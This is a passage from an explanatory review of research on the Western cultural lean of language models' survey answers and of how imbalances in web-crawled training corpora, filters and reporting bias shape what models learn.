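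Models did worst on steerability. When Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from a given country, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. Using software to optimize the prompt with real human answers reduced the ratio to 1.94. These results are evidence against cultural prompting, but even complete failure on this test would not rule out a cultural skew in a model's default answers.

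### Noise on the cultural map

The Inglehart–Welzel map places countries by their answers to ten questions, and Tao and colleagues had found GPT models near northern Europe on it. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with 12 models and measured how much each model's answers varied. They used 30 versions of the instruction, made up of ten wordings ("a typical person", "a world citizen" and so on) in each of three tones: neutral, friendly and combative. They also ran one version ten times to see how much the answers varied by chance. For each model and question, they then calculated:

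noise-to-signal ratio = (R + P) / M

R is the standard deviation of the model's answers across the repeated runs, and P is the standard deviation across the 30 instructions. M is the standard deviation of the different models' average answers to that question. For example, when Gemma2-2B rated the importance of God from 1 to 10, R was 1.62, P was 1.52 and M was 1.90, so the ratio was (1.62 + 1.52) / 1.90 = 1.65. When the ratio is above 1, a single round of questions can't reliably distinguish a model from the average of the group.

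The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs that Nguyen and Ahmad could score. It was above 1 on six of ten questions for GPT-4o but on only two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The test is deliberately strict because it adds R and P. If the two sources of noise are independent, the usual way to combine them is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives Gemma2-2B a ratio of about 1.17.

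M measures differences between models, not between countries. If all 12 models gave nearly the same Swedish answer, M would be close to zero and the ratio could be very high, even though the Swedish lean would be obvious. A high ratio is therefore a good reason not to rank the models, but it doesn't cast doubt on a lean they share. The ratio also describes single answers, whereas studies of cultural skew usually average many. Averaging removes much of the random variation, but not an effect that is present in every prompt.

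Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B's position by 2.41 map units but Qwen2.5-3B's by only 0.11. The larger shift is more than half the distance that Tao and colleagues found between GPT-4o and Jordan, the country farthest from it. A model's nearest country therefore means very little unless the model's position stays about the same under other tones.

Nguyen and Ahmad also found that every model they could place on the map fell on the self-expression side under neutral instructions. The table gives the models' positions. Higher numbers mean more self-expression in one column and more secular values in the other.

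| Model | Developer's country | Self-expression | Secular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| Mistral-7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |
| Phi3-Mini | United States | 3.00 | −1.16 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |
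| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Gemma2-2B | United States | 0.88 | 2.11 |

The friendly and combative tones moved the models further towards self-expression on average, so the neutral tone did not create the lean. The agreement among the ten models is still weaker evidence than ten independent results would be, because three are versions of Qwen, two are versions of GPT-4o, and developers everywhere train on much of the same web text. The models also differ by more than five units in how secular they are.

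### The questionnaire or the training data

Tao and colleagues attributed the Western lean to the text that models train on. Nguyen and Ahmad argue that it reflects the questionnaire, as researchers have given it to models, more than the training text. They reason that if the text were responsible, models built for Chinese or Arabic speakers should move towards Chinese or Arab populations. But the Qwen models stayed on the self-expression side, and AceGPT, which its developers adapted for Arabic, did not move towards Arab countries.

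AceGPT can't support this argument, because Nguyen and Ahmad could not place it on the map. It gave no usable answer about national pride under any of the 30 instructions. When they substituted an artificial middle value, AceGPT landed nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, but they offer this only as an illustration. They describe the missing answers as refusals and suspect safety training, but some of the failures may occur because AceGPT is a small model that is bad at answering in the required format. It did answer the question about pride in five of the ten repeated runs, and it gave usable answers about happiness, hardly a sensitive subject, under only six of the 30 instructions.

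AceGPT would be a poor test of the training-data explanation even with a full set of answers. According to *Arabic Stable LM* (2024), AceGPT's developers took Llama 2, an American model, and trained the 7B version further on 30 billion tokens, or fragments of text, rather than training a model from scratch on Arabic. *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* (2025) notes that English dominates Llama 2's own training data. Western answers from AceGPT would so fit the explanation quite well.

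A better argument for blaming the questionnaire is that random answers can look like a cultural lean. In many countries, most people say that homosexuality and abortion are rarely or never justifiable. A model that picked numbers at random would average near the middle of the scale and look more tolerant than those populations. This could apply to some models. Ye and colleagues cite Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that answers to political questions were uniformly random once they corrected for the position of the options. But random answers can't explain why GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 whenever they gave a usable answer.

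Nguyen and Ahmad asked all their questions in English, so they could not tell whether Chinese models would answer differently in Chinese. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) had already tested this in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, with ten Chinese and ten American models. They compared the models' answers with those of Chinese and American respondents on a 36-item questionnaire on moral values and 19 WVS questions about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are ever justifiable. The models answered more like the Americans on both. On the WVS questions, the effect of the respondents' nationality on their similarity to the models was −.30, and a model's Chinese origin offset it by only .03. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, made only a small difference.

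Refusals weakened this study too, because Haslett and colleagues had to leave five models, two of them Chinese, out of their main WVS comparison. The lean remained, though, when they gave the models a nationality and more of them answered. The moral questionnaire is also a poor measure, because the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. The WVS questions do separate the two populations, and the lean on them came mainly from attitudes to homosexuality, casual sex, corporal punishment and wrongly claimed state benefits.

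In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave Hofstede's survey to five American and five Chinese models, telling them to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries. Both groups matched the United States better than China. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), which used the same survey, reports that DeepSeek-V3 stayed closer to the United States than to China even with Chinese prompts and cultural prompting.

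Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, reached the opposite conclusion. They asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with statements from an online debating site, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned." The American models tended to agree with that statement and the Chinese models tended to disagree. Differences between the two groups of models followed those between American and Chinese people on all six of Hofstede's dimensions. However, the comparison used only statements on which the two groups of models disagreed, so it does not show how often they gave the same answer. Both this finding and that of Haslett and colleagues could hold if Chinese models answer slightly more like Chinese people than American models do, but both groups still answer more like Americans overall.

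None of this rules out training text as the cause, because a developer's nationality doesn't reliably indicate what text its model was trained on. Haslett and colleagues point out that about half the text on the web is in English and that some Chinese developers may have trained on the output of American models. They also suspect that post-training is a cause. To separate these causes, researchers would have to vary the training text while keeping the questionnaire the same.

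### From answers to conduct

Even a stable lean would matter little for social know-how if it were unrelated to how a model treats people. Most of the evidence on this comes from personality questionnaires. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about habits in which models are known to differ, such as refusing requests and adding disclaimers, and put each one to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed very consistent scales, with reliabilities of at least .93 out of 1. Contreras then had 151 people rate the models' replies to ordinary requests. The average correlation between how the models described themselves and how people rated them was .09, so for most of these traits the questionnaire was not a valid measure of behavior. For caution the correlation was −.14, although human raters and AI judges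 largely agreed on which models were cautious.

Questions about specific behaviour predict what a model will do better than questions about general character. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models both kinds of question, then tested their risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy. When a model had just stated its intentions about a task in the same conversation, they predicted its behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict theirs (an average correlation of .40). General personality traits predicted almost nothing. When the questions and tests were in separate conversations, stated intentions still predicted honesty and, in a further test, implicit bias, but they did not predict sycophancy, the behaviour closest to everyday social skill. The researchers measured sycophancy with a version of the classic conformity experiment,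 which tests whether a model gives way to a group.

Values surveys consist of general questions, which researchers rarely put in the same conversation as the conduct they care about. This makes them closer to the conditions in which Kocielnik and colleagues found little or no link between answers and conduct. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) addresses culture more directly. It compared six models' stated values with the actions they chose in different cultural settings and found substantial gaps, which varied with the culture and the topic.

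Researchers can also judge a model's conduct directly, without assuming that its survey answers show how it behaves socially. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native speakers rated six models' replies to a benchmark of 1,623 Arabic prompts, giving 29,214 ratings in all.

### Weaknesses in the human answers

The survey data also have faults, because they are self-reports and some people shade their answers to look good. As Libovický notes, WVS respondents usually speak to an interviewer, who writes down a score. Where admitting an unpopular opinion is embarrassing or dangerous, a country's average answer may be more conventional than its people's real views, which would exaggerate the country's distance from a model.

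Some questions also change meaning when researchers adapt them for a language model. Libovický replaced "your life" with "human life" so that models would be less likely to refuse, but the human respondents had rated the importance of God in their own lives. Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT often failed to answer the original question. The question was the noisiest of the ten with that wording, but only the fifth noisiest with the original.

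Online samples miss people with little or no internet access, who in poorer countries are often older, rural or less educated. This gap, like the word-sorting task that Atari and colleagues used, is more likely to hide a skew than to create one. The WVS largely avoids the problem by interviewing national samples, but attitudes in some countries may have changed since its seventh wave.

### What survives

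Despite these objections, the evidence still shows that models' default answers lean broadly Western. Reversing the answer options or changing the tone can change a model's answers a lot, but these effects could create the pattern only if they pushed most models in the same direction, and no one has shown that they do. The lean also appears with different sets of questions, in models from American and Chinese companies, and in Chinese as well as English. The evidence is strongest for sexual morality and personal autonomy, and much weaker for how secular models are.

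More precise claims, such as which country's answers a model's most resemble or a small difference between two companies' models, should carry little weight unless they hold across several wordings, tones and answer formats. Survey answers are even less reliable as a measure of social skill. A model that rates divorce as justifiable may give blunt advice to a couple in Amman, or it may correctly identify which relative they should speak to first.

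## Who writes the text that models learn from

One explanation for models' Western lean is their training text, though Nguyen and Ahmad dispute it. The explanation holds only if some populations wrote far more of that text than others and models pick up the imbalance in training. Companies publish little about what their leading models train on, so most of the evidence comes from open corpora, whose contents anyone can download and count.

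### Languages and countries in open corpora

Most open corpora begin with Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that collects more than two billion web pages about once a month. According to a Mozilla Foundation study cited on Common Crawl's website, at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive.

English has a much larger share of this text than of the world's speakers, and its share grows at each step from the web towards a finished model. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) compares English's share of speakers, of Common Crawl pages and of the datasets on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share data. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) gives figures for two finished models.

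| Where | Share of English |
|---|---|
| World's speakers | 18% |
| Common Crawl pages | 42% |
| Datasets on Hugging Face, by volume | 57% |
| Training data of Llama 2 (2023) | 89.7% |
| Training data of GPT-3 (2020) | 92.7% |

Both models are old, and newer ones may train on a more even mix. The 18% also includes people who speak English as a second language, many of whom write in it online. A page in English may come from Lagos or Mumbai, so the language of a corpus is only a rough guide to whose habits it records.

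Some counts of English on the web are probably too high. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026. OBDILCI's *English@Web*, from an observatory of language diversity online, gives several reasons to doubt such figures. Language-recognition software tends to report more English than there is, samples of popular websites favour the biggest languages, and a count of websites ignores how many pages each site has in each language. The recognition error could also inflate the Common Crawl figure, but it is too small to close the gap between 18% and 42%.

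Languages other than English are also unevenly represented. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes an open corpus of non-English web text with 73 billion words of Polish and 60 billion of Indonesian, or about 2,000 words per inhabitant of Poland and 200 per inhabitant of Indonesia. German and Spanish have 262 billion words each, although Spanish has several times as many speakers. *DCAD-2000* (2025) describes a corpus of 2,282 languages and classes only 155 of them as having a high or medium amount of text.

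Web addresses give a rough idea of which countries the text comes from, because many end in a country code such as .de for Germany. Common Crawl publishes the shares by continent. The table compares its 2026 figures with each continent's approximate share of the world's population.

| Continent | Share of pages on its country domains | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 29.7% | 9% |
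| Asia | 8.9% | 59% |
| South America | 3.0% | 5% |
| North America | 1.6% | 8% |
| Oceania | 1.5% | 1% |
| Africa | 0.6% | 19% |

The Czech domain alone has 1.1% of the pages, nearly twice as many as all the African domains together. The figure for North America means little, because Americans mostly use .com. The .com and .net domains account for 45% of the crawl, and nobody can tell from those addresses where the pages come from. African writers use .com too, so the table understates how much they contribute, though probably not by enough to change the ranking.

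The crawler's rules add to the imbalance. It prioritises sites near the centre of the web's network of links, so it is less likely to reach a site that few others link to. It also can't collect pages that require a login, which leaves out a lot of social media, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out.

### Text in a language and text by its speakers

Even where a corpus contains text in a small language, ordinary speakers may not have written much of it. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports that text in many African languages rarely comes from African country domains. Iceland's .is domain does appear often, largely because of bible.is, a religious website. A model could learn a language's grammar from scripture but learn little about how its speakers turn down an invitation.

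Governments are another large source. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) matched state media outlets with the pages in FineWeb2. State media supplied 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 6.8% in Khmer, mostly from outlets under government control. In Russian and Chinese, which have far more text from other sources, the shares were 1.0% and 0.2%. Differences in what the crawler reached and what the filters kept may explain part of this pattern.

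Within English, pretraining text leans American. Nayeem and Rafiei compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as "-ize" and "-ise" spellings, and counted them in six pretraining corpora. American forms were more common in all six, with an average share of 73% to 87% for spelling and 61% to 75% for vocabulary. This matters beyond Britain because schools, courts and newspapers in India, Nigeria and Australia also follow largely British conventions. Spelling is only indirect evidence of who wrote a text, though. An Indian novelist's book will look American if it has an American publisher, but the change in spelling doesn't change the manners it describes.

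### Filters

Developers rarely train on a raw web crawl. They first filter out pages that seem to be in the wrong language or of low quality, and these filters remove some people's writing more than others'.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied ten filters that developers had used to select training text for well-known models. The researchers collected 10.3 million English-language websites with an "about" page and used those pages to infer who ran each site and where. They ran the filters on another page from each site. For most of the filters, they simulated discarding the 10% of pages with the lowest scores, so a filter that affected all groups equally would remove 10% of each group's pages.

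The language filter CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. This was partly because many Eastern Asian sites listed products and equipment, a subject that scores badly everywhere. But Asian sites still had the lowest scores on every language filter after Lucy and colleagues controlled for subject and length. The filters misclassified the names of local people, places and products as foreign text. They also gave lower scores to bilingual pages, so a Seoul business's page that addressed customers in both Korean and English could be removed for containing too little English.

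Many quality filters score a page by its resemblance to a reference collection, such as Wikipedia or the pages that Reddit users link to. Filters trained on linked pages strongly favoured news sites, and three of the classifiers removed 16% to 21% of pages from sites in a cluster about blogs. The classifier trained only on Wikipedia removed 20% of the pages by people who described themselves as "momma", twice the average rate. Losing these pages does little harm to a model's factual knowledge, but parents' blogs are one of the few places where people write at length about handling relatives and neighbours.

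All ten filters were more likely to keep pages by individuals than pages by organizations, the opposite of what Lucy and colleagues had expected. They found only a weak link between a page's score and the prestige of its author's occupation, and no significant link with the gross domestic product of the author's country.

A single filter of this kind also has a limited effect on each group's share of the corpus. Suppose a group wrote 10% of a corpus, and a filter removes 20% of that group's pages but only 10% of everyone else's. The group's share falls from 10% to 9%. Developers apply several filters in a row, and some keep only the best-scoring pages, so the combined effect could be much larger. Even so, most of the imbalance between continents is already present in the crawled pages before any filtering.

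Other filters look for offensive words. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that open corpora often underrepresent and misrepresent African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and noted that one widely used block list removes a disproportionate amount of it. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four such filters on English sentences that mentioned a gender or a region. A list of sexual vocabulary flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, while a filter trained on posts from banned Reddit communities flagged 0.4% of them.

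Stranisci and colleagues calculated the 99.3% only among sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so it does not mean that the filters remove nearly all text about Central Americans. The figure also describes text about a group, regardless of who wrote it. Their more direct evidence that the filters remove harmless text comes from two student annotators, who would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences in a sample of 500.

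### How a text predictor inherits the skew

An uneven corpus affects a model's default answers because pretraining rewards the model for matching the proportions in its text. Suppose people accept a first offer of food in 74% of the passages that begin in a certain way. A model that gives acceptance a probability of p receives an average penalty of

−0.74 log p − 0.26 log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p is exactly 0.74. The best prediction therefore reproduces the mix of people who wrote the passages. If c stands for the culture that a passage comes from, the probability of a reply is

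P(reply | prompt) = Σ P(c | prompt) × P(reply | prompt, c)

where Σ means adding up over all cultures. The first factor is the probability that a passage beginning like the prompt comes from culture c. The second is the probability of that reply in text from culture c. The model doesn't need an internal list of cultures for this to hold, because the formula describes the text that it is learning to predict.

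With invented numbers, suppose 80% of the passages that give no hint of place come from a culture whose members accept a first offer 90% of the time. The other 20% come from a culture whose members accept it 10% of the time. The model then accepts with probability

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

If the software picks replies at random, about one guest in four declines. If it always takes the likeliest reply, every guest accepts, and the second culture disappears from the output although it supplied a fifth of the text.

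Now suppose the prompt mentions that the host lives in Tehran, and this raises the probability of the second culture to 95%. The probability of accepting falls to

0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14

and a model that takes the likeliest reply now declines. Its default came from the first culture's larger share of the text, and the knowledge of the second culture was there all along. A skewed default is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks knowledge of other societies.

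The cue fails if the model learned the second culture's pattern badly. With too few examples, the model might fill the gap with habits from better-documented places and give that culture a 60% chance of accepting instead of 10%. The same cue then produces 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.9, or about 0.62, so the guest from the second culture still usually takes the rice. More explicit prompts can't help much, because even complete certainty about the culture would only lower the figure to 0.60.

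A cue can also be too weak to identify the culture. *MAPLE* (2026) found a country code in 42.7% of the web addresses in one training corpus, so a model trained with the addresses gets a useful label for many pages. For the rest, it has to rely on the language, names and places in the text. When Nayeem and Rafiei asked models for British English, the output moved towards British forms, but American forms sometimes remained more common.

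*Which Humans?*, by Atari and colleagues, found that a GPT model was an outlier from every nation on some groups of questions. The formula also helps explain this result. A weighted average of several populations always lies within their range, so a model that only mixed national habits could not fall outside it. Taking the likeliest reply can produce such an outlier. In the invented example, it makes the model accept 100% of the time, more often than either culture does. Post-training could have the same effect, as could a corpus whose writers differ from their compatriots.

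### Tracing answers back to the text

In a real model, the skew could come from either factor in the formula. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) studied the second factor in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*. They named the culture in the prompt, then searched the training text for the source of each answer. They used OLMo-7B, whose training corpus, Dolma, is open to search.

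Researchers gave a language model unfinished passages such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" and collected 300 continuations for each of 110 cultures, then did the same for clothing. A second model picked out the foods and garments in the continuations. For each item, the researchers looked for documents that could have taught the first model to link it with the culture. A document counted if it mentioned the item and the culture within 2,048 tokens of each other and named that culture at least as often as all others combined. If it named the culture less often than that, but at least half as often as the others combined, the item had to be within two sentences of the culture.

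For each item, such as biryani, Li and colleagues then calculated what share of the documents mentioning it linked it to each culture in this way. If one culture's share was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the others, they classed the link as memorized. By this test, 46% of the foods and 26% of the garments came from memorized links.

In the other answers, where the model lacked such a link, it named items that it gave to more than half of all cultures, such as T-shirts, or used a general word such as "robe". It also named items from better-documented neighbouring cultures, such as a kimono for a Korean. Cultures that appeared more often in Dolma had more memorized items, and their items were more likely to appear in answers about other cultures. Some rarely mentioned cultures had no memorized items.

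These results are consistent with the explanation that naming the culture fails because the model never learned enough about it. They are limited evidence of cause, because Li and colleagues compared the model's answers with counts in the text and did not retrain it on a different corpus. The test also looks for what sets a culture apart, but chicken and rice are common dinners in dozens of countries, so a model that gives them as answers for every culture may be generic but correct. The method works better for things with names, which researchers can search for, than for manners.

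Haneda, Kishinami and colleagues (2026), in *WikiOriginQA*, linked the corpus to factual knowledge in larger models. They assumed that Wikipedia usually covers local knowledge first in the local language, so an article's earliest language edition shows where the knowledge comes from. GPT-5 wrote questions from articles that first appeared in English or in one of eight other languages (Afrikaans, Catalan, Estonian, Georgian, Japanese, Pashto, Slovak and Ukrainian). A manual check found that 96 of the 108 Japanese questions concerned Japan.

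GPT-5, a Japanese model and several sizes of the Chinese model Qwen3 then answered the questions in English. Most did better on knowledge that first appeared in English, and the advantage was greater for larger models. For the languages with enough questions to compare, the models also did better when the subject had an English article as well as a local one. This second pattern also appeared when the researchers asked questions in some of the original languages, so translation was not the main reason.

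Haneda and colleagues suggest that knowledge has to spread into English before models learn it well. They acknowledge that questions about subjects with an English article may instead be easier because those subjects are better known. The samples are also small, with only about 19 of the Japanese questions covering subjects that had an English article. Automatic marking understated what the models knew. GPT-5 got 29 of the 108 Japanese questions right by exact match, and a manual check found another 14 correct answers, mostly with different spellings.

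If Haneda and colleagues are right, the amount of text in a language is an incomplete measure of what a model learns about its speakers. A custom that Georgians describe only in Georgian may influence a model less than one that a few travel writers have described in English. The travel writers' descriptions would also reflect an outsider's understanding of the custom.

### People who are not online

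Within a country, the text represents only people who write online or whom others write about. In *Implicit bias in digital health*, Gao, Feng and Jahng (2025) tested whether models' answers fit internet users better than non-users. They put 42 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3, 100 times each in English and in Chinese, and compared the answers with those of respondents in ten countries. The paper treats the questions as measures of attitudes to health, although the survey covers values more generally. The paper's measure of fit runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model and the group chose each option equally often.

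With English prompts, GPT-5's fit was 0.63 for internet users and 0.58 for non-users. The gap between users and non-users was about 0.03 for DeepSeek and Qwen in both languages, and smaller and not statistically significant for Gemini. Across the ten countries, models also tended to fit better where more people were online.

The pattern is consistent with models learning from people who write online, but the comparison can't isolate that cause. Internet users are generally better educated, and education made at least as much difference as internet use. GPT-5's fit was 0.65 for people with a university education and 0.58 for others. Most of the models also fitted people over 50 better than younger people, although older people are less likely to be online. Gao and colleagues suggest that books and news media cover older people's health even when older people don't write about it.

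The measure of fit may also favour some groups for a reason unrelated to the training text. On average, models chose the same answer to a question more than 80% of the time, at almost any setting for randomness. Such a model will be a better fit for a group that largely agrees than for a divided one, and Gao and colleagues found that fit did rise with agreement. If internet users agree more with one another on these questions, that could explain part of their advantage.

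The same paper also has a result on the effect of cues. When the researchers told GPT-5 to answer as a Lebanese woman over 50, its fit with that group rose from 0.32 to 0.66, about as high as its default fit with university graduates. The formula predicts this when a model has learned a group's views but gives them little weight by default. However, the paper gives May 2024 as the date it accessed all four models, before any of them was released. Either the date or the model names must be wrong, so the exact figures deserve little trust until another team repeats the work.

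### Text written with models

Training corpora now include text written by earlier language models. Wilson and colleagues report that around 40% of the roughly 10 trillion tokens used to pretrain Microsoft's Phi-4 came from other AI models. People also publish text they wrote with a chatbot's help, and crawlers collect it. The argument that this makes new corpora more uniform relies more on how models behave than on measurements of the corpora.

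In the invented example, 74% of the guests in unmarked text accept the first offer. Suppose a developer builds a new corpus with 60% of its passages from the old one and 40% from a model. If the model's replies are random picks, its guests also accept 74% of the time and the mix stays the same. If it always takes the likeliest reply, all its guests accept, and the rate in the new corpus rises to

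0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.844

The share of guests who decline has fallen from 26% to about 16% in one step, although no one has changed their habits. The effect depends on how narrow the model's output is, and the answers Gao and colleagues collected were much closer to the narrow case.

Nayeem and Rafiei found that models wrote mostly American English when the prompt did not specify a variety, which suggests how the same thing could happen to style. If a Nigerian student who learned British conventions at school asks a chatbot to tidy up an essay, the student may publish it with American ones, and a later crawl will collect it as more American text. Developers can also counter this skew by, for example, asking a model for thousands of dialogues set in Tehran. That can raise the share of such scenes, but their quality depends on how well the model had learned Iranian habits from text written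 by people.

The sources of web text have become more varied. Between 2018 and 2026, the share of Common Crawl pages on .com and .net domains fell from 54% to 45%, while Asia's country domains rose from 5.9% to 8.9% and Africa's from 0.4% to 0.6%. In December 2024, Common Crawl also began asking speakers of languages other than English to suggest websites, to reduce the excess of English. But these figures classify pages only by domain, so text that a chatbot wrote in the style of an American advice column still counts as Indonesian if it is on an Indonesian domain.

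## What people write down and what they leave out

Training text would give a distorted picture of social life even if every society supplied a fair share of it, because people write about only part of what they do. They seldom mention what everyone around them already knows. They publish a lot of news and advertising but hardly any ordinary conversation. When they describe their own conduct, they tend to make it look better than it was. People do this within any one society, so adding more text from Tehran or Lagos would not solve the problem.

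### What everyone already knows

How often people write about an event is a poor guide to how often it happens. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this mismatch reporting bias. In a very large collection of web text, "murdered" appeared more often than "blinked" or "exhaled", so a program that learned from these counts would conclude that murder is more common than breathing out. The mismatch arises largely because writers leave out what their readers can fill in. Someone describing a dinner party will mention the argument about politics but not that the guests sat down to eat.

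The number of times an event appears in text depends on two things:

mentions = occurrences × chance that someone writes about one

Suppose, using invented numbers, that guests in a city decline the first offer of food at 95,000 dinners and accept it at 5,000. Residents write about one refusal in 1,000, because refusing is routine, but about one acceptance in 20, because a greedy guest makes a good story. Their text contains 95 refusals and 250 acceptances, so guests accept in 72% of the written cases but at only 5% of the dinners.

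Now suppose foreign visitors attend another 1,000 dinners in the same city and see 950 refusals. The custom is new to them, so they describe one refusal in five, which adds 190 descriptions to the text. The visitors saw about 1% of the refusals but wrote two thirds of the descriptions. A society's most basic rules may therefore appear mainly in the writing of outsiders, such as travellers, missionaries, anthropologists and writers of business guides.

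Outsiders' accounts also have gaps. Visitors notice what differs from home, so an American in Tehran may write pages about refusing rice and nothing about the customs that Iranians and Americans share. Visitors may also misread what they see, for example by mistaking a polite refusal for a lie. Reporting bias also affects what Americans write about their own customs. Few would write that "How are you?" is usually a greeting and not a request for information, but a handbook for foreign students might.

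Reporting bias affects explanations of a rule more than examples of it. A Persian short story may show a guest declining food twice and then accepting, simply because the story includes a meal. A language model can learn from that exchange even if the story never explains it. Such scenes also preserve the order and wording of the exchange, which a guidebook usually leaves out. How much the bias matters for social know-how therefore depends on how much of the text shows people dealing with one another.

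### Hardly any ordinary conversation

Linguists use the word register for a kind of text defined by its situation and purpose, such as news, advice or conversation. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) used a classifier's register labels for English pages in the HPLT corpus, which draws on Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. The table shows roughly how many tokens they had for each main register.

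| Register | Typical contents | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Informational description | Wikis, information sites | 695 |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 545 |
| Informational persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 421 |
| Opinion | Reviews, opinion blogs, sermons | 416 |
| Interactive discussion | Forums | 314 |
| Machine translation | Automatically translated pages | 306 |
| How-to instructions | Recipes, instructions | 100 |
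| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 32 |
| Lyrical | Song lyrics, poems | 20 |

Spoken text, such as interviews and speeches, makes up only about 1% of the total, and most of the speakers know they have an audience. No register corresponds to a family talking in the kitchen or two colleagues complaining on the way to lunch. News makes up most of the narrative text, and it covers ordinary dealings between people mainly when something has gone wrong.

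Of the large categories, forum discussion is the closest to unscripted talk, and it makes up about a tenth of the total. But people on forums mostly write to strangers, can think for an hour before replying, and can leave an argument without having to see the other person the next day. Their posts also lack the pauses and changes of tone that let a host tell whether a guest is refusing out of politeness or really means no.

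To see how much register matters, Myntti and colleagues trained a separate small model on each register. The models all had the same design, with 1.71 billion parameters, and trained on up to 100 billion tokens. The researchers tested them on nine standard benchmarks, covering subjects such as school science, physical common sense and general knowledge. A model trained on the unfiltered mixture had a higher average score than any model trained on a single register. Among the single-register models, those trained on descriptions and instructions did best. The model trained on opinion came a surprising fourth, and those trained on news, forum discussion and speech did poorly.

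The researchers also trained models on mixtures of registers. Combining instructions, descriptions and opinion greatly improved scores, but the average score fell when forum discussion or speech was part of the mixture. A developer who chose training text by these scores would therefore cut back on the registers closest to ordinary talk.

The scores are a poor basis for that choice if the aim is social skill, because only one of the nine benchmarks, SIQA, deals with social situations. A register could teach a model a lot about people and still lower the average. Narrative text did help on SIQA, although it did little for science questions. Myntti and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks put some registers, such as song lyrics, at a disadvantage.

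Even SIQA tests only whether a model can reason about a social situation, not whether it can handle one. The experiments also used only English text and small models. They are good evidence that register affects what a model learns, but they don't show which registers would teach it to behave well in social situations.

### Putting oneself in a good light

People also control what others learn about them. A manager who won a promotion partly by flattering a director is more likely to post about hard work and generous mentors than about the flattery. Someone who ended a friendship out of envy may write that the two grew apart. Both accounts leave out the move or motive that a student of social strategy would most want to know. Writers don't always leave these things out deliberately, because much social skill is tacit and people may not know how they won somebody over.

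In a 2023 preprint, *Should large language models replace human participants?*, the psychologist M. J. Crockett and the anthropologist Lisa Messeri called a skew of this kind HYPER-WEIRD. Sohail and Zhang (2025), in *Using large language models to facilitate academic work in the psychological sciences*, explain that the attitudes that dominate training text are WEIRD and also "Hegemonic, Young, and Publicly ExpRessed". Hegemonic attitudes are those of a society's dominant groups.

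Crockett and Messeri have since developed the argument about dominant groups. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) warn scientists against an "illusion of objectivity", the belief that an AI tool has no standpoint or can represent every standpoint. They argue that such tools reflect the standpoints of their developers and training data. In *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, Crockett (2026) adds that language models entrench dominant viewpoints and make them harder to see. Both papers base their arguments on earlier scholarship and do not measure the skew.

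The evidence for the label "hegemonic" is uneven, but Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) offer some support for it in *The Personality Trap*. They gave five models 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to describe the person behind each set, including the person's race, religion and politics. GPT-4o made 99% of these people white, 85% agnostic and only about one in a thousand conservative. The answers mentioned none of these traits, so they had to come from the model's default picture of a typical person.

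The evidence for "young" is weaker. The imagined people in the same study were mostly young, but the answers came from a simulation of a population with an average age of about 19, which may have influenced the models. Gao and colleagues had found that most models' survey answers fit people over 50 better than younger people.

Text from a web crawl is "publicly expressed" almost by definition, and that part of the label matters most for social know-how. A crawler can collect a company's statement about why its director left, but not the phone calls that forced the director out.

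### Where people reveal their motives

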